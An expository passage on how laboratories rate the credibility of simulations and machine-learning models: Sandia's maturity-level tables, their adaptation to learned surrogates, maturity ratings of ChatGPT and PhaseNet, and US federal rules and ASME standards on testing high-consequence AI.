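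Suppose a co-scientist proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20 are correct. A screening step keeps 90 percent of the correct ones and rejects 95 percent of the others, which leaves 18 correct and 49 wrong. Testing these 67 one at a time, at two weeks each, would take more than two and a half years. Another 1,000 proposals would only lengthen the queue. If the screening step instead rejected 99 percent of the wrong hypotheses, about 28 would remain, and testing them would take just over a year. The laboratory would therefore gain more from reliable estimates of which hypotheses are likely to be right than from a model that proposes them faster.

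## Rating whether the evidence is enough for the intended use

After testing a model's intervals, explanations and code, a laboratory still has to judge whether the results justify relying on the model for a particular decision. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, faced this problem with physics simulations well before machine learning made it common. They devised a table that records how thoroughly a team has examined its model. Sandia has since adapted the table to machine-learning models, and some of its researchers have helped write a second one for systems such as ChatGPT. Both tables are voluntary. Some binding government rules also base the evidence they require on the consequences of failure, but they are much less detailed.

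### Six elements and four levels

In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) rate a simulation on six elements. Two are how faithfully it represents the system's geometry and how far its physics and material models rest on physical laws rather than fits to data. Another two are code verification, which covers whether the program solves its equations correctly, and solution verification, which covers whether numerical errors or human mistakes have distorted a particular calculation. The last two are validation and uncertainty quantification (UQ), which includes finding the inputs that affect the result most.

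Each element receives a level from 0 to 3. For UQ, the levels are:

| Level | What the team has done about uncertainty | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Relied on judgment and run the simulation only with fixed inputs | Early scoping studies |
| 1 | Carried uncertainties through to the result without separating aleatoric from epistemic; made many strong assumptions, such as bell curves for most inputs | Design support |
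| 2 | Kept the two kinds separate, measured sensitivity to most parameters and estimated the errors of the uncertainty calculation itself; had some peer review | Helping to qualify a component |
| 3 | Treated both kinds comprehensively, including errors in the model's form and from extrapolation; made no significant assumptions; had independent review | Certification based mainly on the simulation |

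The level a project needs depends on how serious the consequences of the decision are and how much the decision depends on the model. Levels 2 and 3 are both meant for high-consequence systems, but at level 3 the decision rests mainly on the simulation, while at level 2 it also rests on other evidence. By this reasoning, a neural network that controls a power grid by itself needs stronger evidence than one whose every proposal goes through a conventional solver, even if an overload would do the same damage in both cases.

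Oberkampf and colleagues want assessors to score the work before anyone compares the scores with the requirements, because a team that knows it needs a 2 may be inclined to give that score. In their example, a simulation scores 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the six elements, and the project requires 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The simulation meets the requirements for physics models and code verification, but falls two levels short on solution verification and three on UQ. A manager can use these gaps to decide where to spend the next part of the budget.

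The scores measure how well a team has examined its model, not how accurate the model is. Oberkampf and colleagues found that users commonly confuse the two. Suppose a team that had ignored uncertainty varies the strength of the welds in a component and finds that this changes the result a great deal. Its UQ score rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are no more accurate, but the person deciding now knows how uncertain they are. A model could even earn a 3 for validation if careful experiments showed that its errors are large.

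Solution verification is an exception, because its higher levels do require small numerical errors. If these errors were large, a comparison with an experiment would not test the physics model alone, and numerical errors might cancel errors in the physics. For the same reason, validation and UQ can score at most two levels above the lower of the two verification scores. This cap is generous, because a team that has no idea how large its numerical errors are can still score 2 for validation, a level associated with high-consequence systems.

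### From simulations to learned models

*Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) describes a later version as a tool for expert elicitation, the structured collection of specialists' judgments. Sandia used it mainly for nuclear weapons simulations. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticizes the scheme for applying mainly to 3D models. This criticism is too strong, because the 2007 version already allowed for simulations without geometry. For example, assessors can rate how faithfully a circuit diagram represents the real electrical circuit.

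Machine learning required larger changes. Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, proposed a new set of six elements, and Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* gives a question for each element of a closely related version:

| Simulation element | Machine-learning element | What assessors ask |
|---|---|---|
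| Geometric fidelity | Data representation | Do the data represent the cases of interest? |
| Physics models | Domain awareness | Which physical behavior must the model preserve, and does it? |
| Code verification and solution verification | Code and solution evaluation | Can the team assure the quality of the software? |
| None | Explainability | Can the model's users understand its solutions? |
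| Validation | Validation | Do predictions agree with true values that the training did not use? |
| UQ | UQ | Which sources of uncertainty can the team reduce, and which not? |

Validation and UQ carried over most easily, since researchers already study both for learned models. Data representation replaced geometry because a learned model gets most of its structure from data, whereas a simulation gets its structure from physics and uses data mainly for adjustment and testing. "Physics models" became the broader "domain awareness" because developers may want a model to respect knowledge from other fields too.

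Explainability became an element because machine-learning researchers have made explanations one of their main ways to win users' trust. Acquesta concludes that somebody therefore has to assess how mature the explanation methods are. Evidence from clinicians and other users was mixed on whether explanations improve decisions, but the argument does not depend on their doing so. If people are going to rely on explanations anyway, a rating can at least show whether anyone has checked them.

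Goode, Acquesta and colleagues (2024) propose levels for this element in *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations*. At level 0 the team applies no explanation method, and at level 1 it applies some. At level 2 it must explain both single predictions and the model's general behavior, and assess whether the explanations are faithful to the model. At level 3 this work must be comprehensive, and people outside the institution must review it. From level 1 up, a team that chooses an opaque model must also justify, with increasing rigor, why a more complex model is better. This requirement is a compromise between Rudin, who wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and London, who would accept an opaque model with good evidence of accuracy.

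The explainability levels remain hard to apply because there is no agreed standard for a good explanation and there are few tools for diagnosing a bad one. *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*, a follow-up poster by Goode, Acquesta and colleagues from March 2025, still presents the levels as a proposal.

### Why verification has no direct counterpart

Engineers who verify a simulation ask whether it solves its equations correctly. They can check this on a problem with a known exact answer. The program divides space into a grid, and the error should shrink at a predictable rate as the grid gets finer. Suppose the algorithm is "second-order", so that halving the grid spacing should cut the error to a quarter. If the errors on three successive grids are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.005, the observed order is:

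p = ln(0.08 / 0.02) / ln 2 = 2

The program behaves as designed. If the errors had been 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, the observed order would be 1, and the engineers would look for a mistake in the code.

A typical neural network has no such equations to solve. Its developers choose a structure, and training searches for weights that fit the data. The nearest theoretical result is the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network with the right weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find those weights, and training can get stuck on weights that are only better than nearby ones. Adding neurons also doesn't reduce the error at a known rate, so there is no expected value of p to compare with. For this reason, Acquesta considers code and solution evaluation one of the hardest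 elements to define.

Developers can still check parts of the process. They can test whether the software reads the right units and calculates its training updates correctly, or train the network on data from a known function and see how closely it recovers that function. They can also compare a surrogate with the simulation it imitates. The proofs for power-grid networks go further by showing that the finished network meets a stated limit, but they cover only that limit.

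Combining a network with equations makes some of the old checks possible again but adds new uncertainties. In Acquesta's example, an epidemic model uses ordinary equations to describe how people become infected and recover, and a network learns a correction for what the equations leave out. The correction can reduce the error in the model's form, but the team then has to account for uncertainty in the network's weights, structure and numerical errors, as well as in the original parameters. Until the team does so, a model that fits past infections better could still get a lower UQ score.

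Sandia News reports that the laboratory has tested and refined the machine-learning version on a broad set of prototypes, but gives no results. Other work is at a similar stage. In *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024) assessed a network that stands in for a simulation of airflow around a wing section, and noted that evidence for surrogates "has yet to reach a standard form". Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* describes a project, guided by the 2007 scheme, on how to judge learned predictions when experimental data are scarce or expensive. GW Engineering's *New Research Outlines Recommendations for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a journal has published recommendations for adapting verification and validation to scientific machine learning.

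### A surrogate with a 3 and a 0

Suppose a surrogate predicts how hot an electronic component gets in a fire. The component fails at 200 °C. For one kind of fire, the surrogate predicts 170 °C with a 95 percent interval from 160 to 180 °C, so the component appears safe. The team has separated the two kinds of uncertainty, tested the interval's coverage on held-out simulations and invited outside reviewers, who give the surrogate a 3 for UQ.

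Nobody has compared the training simulations with the fires the component might be exposed to, so data representation scores 0. Every simulation had an intact casing, but in a real crash the casing may crack, which would raise the temperature by 50 °C to 220 °C. The interval does not account for this, and further tests on held-out simulations would not reveal the problem because their casings are intact too.

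Strict reviewers would not give a rating of 3, since level 3 includes uncertainty from extrapolating to the conditions of use. But they would first have to know that the surrogate was extrapolating, which they would have learned by answering the question about data representation.

If the other four elements all score 2, the surrogate's average is (0 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 6, or 1.83. A second surrogate that scores 2 on everything except a 1 for UQ has the same average. If the intended use requires a 2 on every element, the first surrogate's team may have to run thousands of new simulations, retrain the surrogate, and repeat its validation and UQ. The second surrogate's team has to improve its uncertainty analysis, using data it already has.

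The average also depends on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the levels. The levels are ordered, but the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 0 to 1. If assessors called the top level 6 instead of 3, the order would stay the same, but the first surrogate's average would rise to 2.33 while the second's stayed at 1.83. The first surrogate, whose data included no cracked casing, would then look better, although the evidence had not changed. Fractional scores such as 1.5, which Oberkampf and colleagues found useful, encourage people to treat the levels as measurements.

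They advise against combining scores at all, and compare averaging them to estimating a chain's strength from the average strength of its links. Because they expect managers to ask for a summary anyway, they recommend always reporting the minimum, average and maximum together. The first surrogate would get 0, 1.8 and 3, and the second 1, 1.8 and 2, so the first surrogate's zero would remain visible.

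However, the minimum doesn't show which element is weak. In their example, 24 scores for four subsystems become 0, 1.1 and 2. The 0 represents three zeros, one for solution verification in one subsystem and two for code verification and UQ in another. Comparing each score with its own requirement avoids this problem and takes one more table.

A cap like the one for verification, letting UQ score at most two levels above data representation, would only lower the surrogate's 3 to a 2, which would still suggest that the surrogate is ready to help qualify a component. A stricter cap, letting neither UQ nor validation score above data representation, would lower both to 0. That seems closer to what the team knows about fires with a cracked casing, but it would give no credit for careful work on the other fires.

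### Ratings of ChatGPT and an earthquake detector

The 2007 scheme relies on assessors being able to inspect the model, which is often impossible with a commercial language model. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a scale around what users need to know, which they wanted experts to be able to explain to others within an hour-long meeting. It has five dimensions, each rated from level 1 to 4, so level 1 corresponds roughly to level 0 in the older scheme. A system must meet every criterion for a level to receive it, and fractional levels are not allowed.

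They rated two systems, each for one task. The first was ChatGPT, running GPT-4 Turbo without web access, for answering nuclear science questions that arise when an analyst checks a site report against nonproliferation agreements. The second was an ensemble of PhaseNet networks, which detect when a seismic event's primary and secondary waves reach a sensor. Analysts use these times to locate the event and help determine whether it was an earthquake or a mining explosion. This rating applies to events in Italy, where the training data came from.

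| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 2 | 3 | ChatGPT: tested only on related tasks. PhaseNet: tested on the task itself, with an uncertainty estimate |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 | ChatGPT: some related tests and warnings to users. PhaseNet: robustness not measured |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 | ChatGPT: secret weights, no citations. PhaseNet: experts can experiment with the weights |
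| Safety and security | 2 | 1 | ChatGPT: guardrails, but questions go to an outside company. PhaseNet: neither considered |
| Usability | 3 | 1 | ChatGPT: polished interface. PhaseNet: requires programming |

Steinmetz and colleagues do not average these scores, and averaging would be misleading. It would give ChatGPT 2.0 and PhaseNet 1.6, although PhaseNet scores higher on the two dimensions that most directly affect whether an analyst can tell if an answer is right. ChatGPT's advantage comes largely from its interface. A pleasant interface could even be a hazard when nobody can trace the answers, because it makes them easier to rely on.

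PhaseNet's low scores matter less than they appear to. It is an offline research tool for seismologists, so it hardly needs guardrails against misuse, and Steinmetz and colleagues think modest technical work would raise its usability to 2. Its lack of robustness tests is more serious, because noise at a sensor could delay the detected arrival of a wave and shift the estimated location of the event. The published ratings don't include the level each task requires, so readers have to judge which low scores disqualify a system.

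The performance scores need similar care. ChatGPT ranked 32nd on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and 50th on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between competing models' answers. These ranks compare ChatGPT with other systems but do not show how often it is wrong about nuclear science. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest testing it on NuclearQA, which has 100 questions. If ChatGPT answered 80 correctly, its accuracy would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, but that result would still be far more informative than a rank. The rating does not apply to the much stronger models OpenAI has released since.

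PhaseNet received its rating of 3 partly because the ensemble estimates uncertainty. The criteria for level 3 do not require evidence that this estimate is calibrated, even though the members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer, as they did for Hurricane Lee.

The five dimensions cover the three requirements unevenly. Uncertainty is part of the performance dimension and interpretability makes up most of the transparency dimension, but no dimension covers verification, which checks whether developers built the software correctly. This omission is understandable because the scale has to work with closed products. However, a laboratory that writes its own model would also need the older scheme's verification elements.

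### Official rules and technical standards

The US Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, issued binding rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. An AI use counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Like Sandia's test, this one combines the consequence of a decision with how much the decision relies on the model. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

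The memorandum has one threshold, while Sandia's scale has four levels. It doesn't set an acceptable level of error or coverage, so an agency could satisfy the testing rule with even a poor experiment. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, which account for many of the uses Sandia developed its scale for. The Department of Energy's plan for defining high-impact uses follows the same approach.

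The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software and test the system under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. Senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before deployment, though some defensive systems are exempt. Whether a weapon needs this review depends mainly on what it can do by itself, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ranks AI by autonomy. Changes to a fielded system require further testing. The directive lets the officials responsible for each weapon decide how much testing to do.

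Technical standards could supply the missing detail. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has one for simulations of medical devices, V&V 40, which sets the evidence a model needs according to its influence on a decision and the consequences of being wrong. ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) works through the case of a simulation that finds which size of an artificial knee part is most likely to fail a fatigue test. The simulation uses ordinary mechanics and no machine learning.

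ASME's subcommittee for machine learning, VVUQ 70, is now writing its own credibility framework. ASME's *Committee Meetings Schedule* lists a subcommittee meeting in May 2026. The chair, Joshua Kaizer of the NRC, proposes a framework in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. It covers only models that predict physical values, so it would suit the heat flux networks but not ChatGPT. Whereas Sandia adapted a scheme for physics simulations to data-driven models, Kaizer starts with data-driven models and treats a physics-based model as one about which engineers know more than they can learn from the data.

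Broader standards are also unfinished. A draft international standard on verifying and validating AI systems went back to the committee in October 2025 without being published (ISO/IEC, 2025). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has outlined a draft standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and plans to submit the finished draft to the committee that represents the United States in the international work. Until such standards are complete, an agency that must test a high-impact model has to decide for itself how much testing is enough.

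### Who assigns the scores

Both maturity models rely on insiders. Oberkampf and colleagues want people with detailed knowledge of each element to score it, and Steinmetz and colleagues want an expert familiar with the system. Outsiders would take longer and might miss faults that the developers know about. But developers may miss problems they never thought to check for, and they have an interest in a good score.

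The higher levels require review by others. In the 2007 scheme, level 3 calls for independent reviewers. The requirement for level 2 is less clear, because the report's summary mentions an external group but its detailed description mentions an internal one. A team could therefore reach level 2, which is meant for high-consequence systems, with reviewers from its own institution.

Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their criteria are subjective. They report one rating for each system and no measure of how often different raters agree. A laboratory could easily measure this by having two groups score the same ten models separately. If the groups often differed by a level or more, a one-level gap between a score and a requirement would mean little.

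### Whether the scores predict failures

Neither maturity model comes with evidence that the models it rates highly fail less often. Oberkampf and colleagues base their argument on two decades of experience with simulations and on large risk studies of reactors and nuclear waste. They expect that accuracy will usually improve as scores rise, but they did not test this.

To test the scores, laboratories would have to record them before the outcomes are known. Suppose they followed 40 models, half with high scores and half with low, and 2 of the high-scoring models failed compared with 8 of the low-scoring ones. Useless scores would still produce a difference at least that large in the expected direction about 3 percent of the time, so even this clear result would need repeating. Few laboratories have 40 comparable models with known failures. Laboratories could learn more quickly by measuring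 the coverage of each model's intervals, because every prediction with a measured outcome would count.

Defenders can answer that the scales are meant for communication, not forecasting. In early trials, Oberkampf and colleagues found that the main benefit was conversation. Assessors learned about elements they had ignored, and customers had to decide how much evidence they needed. This defense is reasonable as long as nobody uses the scores to pass or fail a model. Once a project sets a required level for each element, people will treat a score that meets it as a sign that the model is safe to use.

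Kaizer argues that most credibility frameworks may miss new kinds of error because they are built from experts' experience of past ones. He proposes starting from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and asking whether a team can reasonably show that each one holds. This could make the list of questions more complete, though people would still choose the axioms and judge the evidence.

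The autonomous laboratory in Berkeley is a useful test of both approaches. Asking whether the data represented the possible products would have pointed to the laboratory's mistake, but an assessor would have needed to already know about the missing disordered compounds to answer correctly.

### Paperwork and tests

A team can end up filling in a table of scores just to satisfy a manager. Each higher level also takes much more time and money, some of which could go to experiments. Swiler and Knupp, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, reply that the table is a communication tool and must come with a discussion of the supporting evidence. Used this way, it can lead to more tests. A low validation score exposes poor coordination between the people running simulations and those running validation experiments, which Oberkampf and colleagues report was one of the most damaging problems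 in weapons simulation.

The 2007 scheme also leaves documentation, traceability and reproducibility out of the scores, on the grounds that they prove the evidence exists but don't improve its quality. This avoids rewarding paperwork, but it allows a high score for work that nobody can find or repeat.

The criteria are also flexible about methods. According to Goode and colleagues, assessors check whether a team has met a requirement, without prescribing how. This lets one scale serve many fields, but weak and strong methods can earn the same level. For example, nuclear engineers compared three methods on reactor measurements. Each would count as quantifying uncertainty, although their 95 percent bands could not all have been right.
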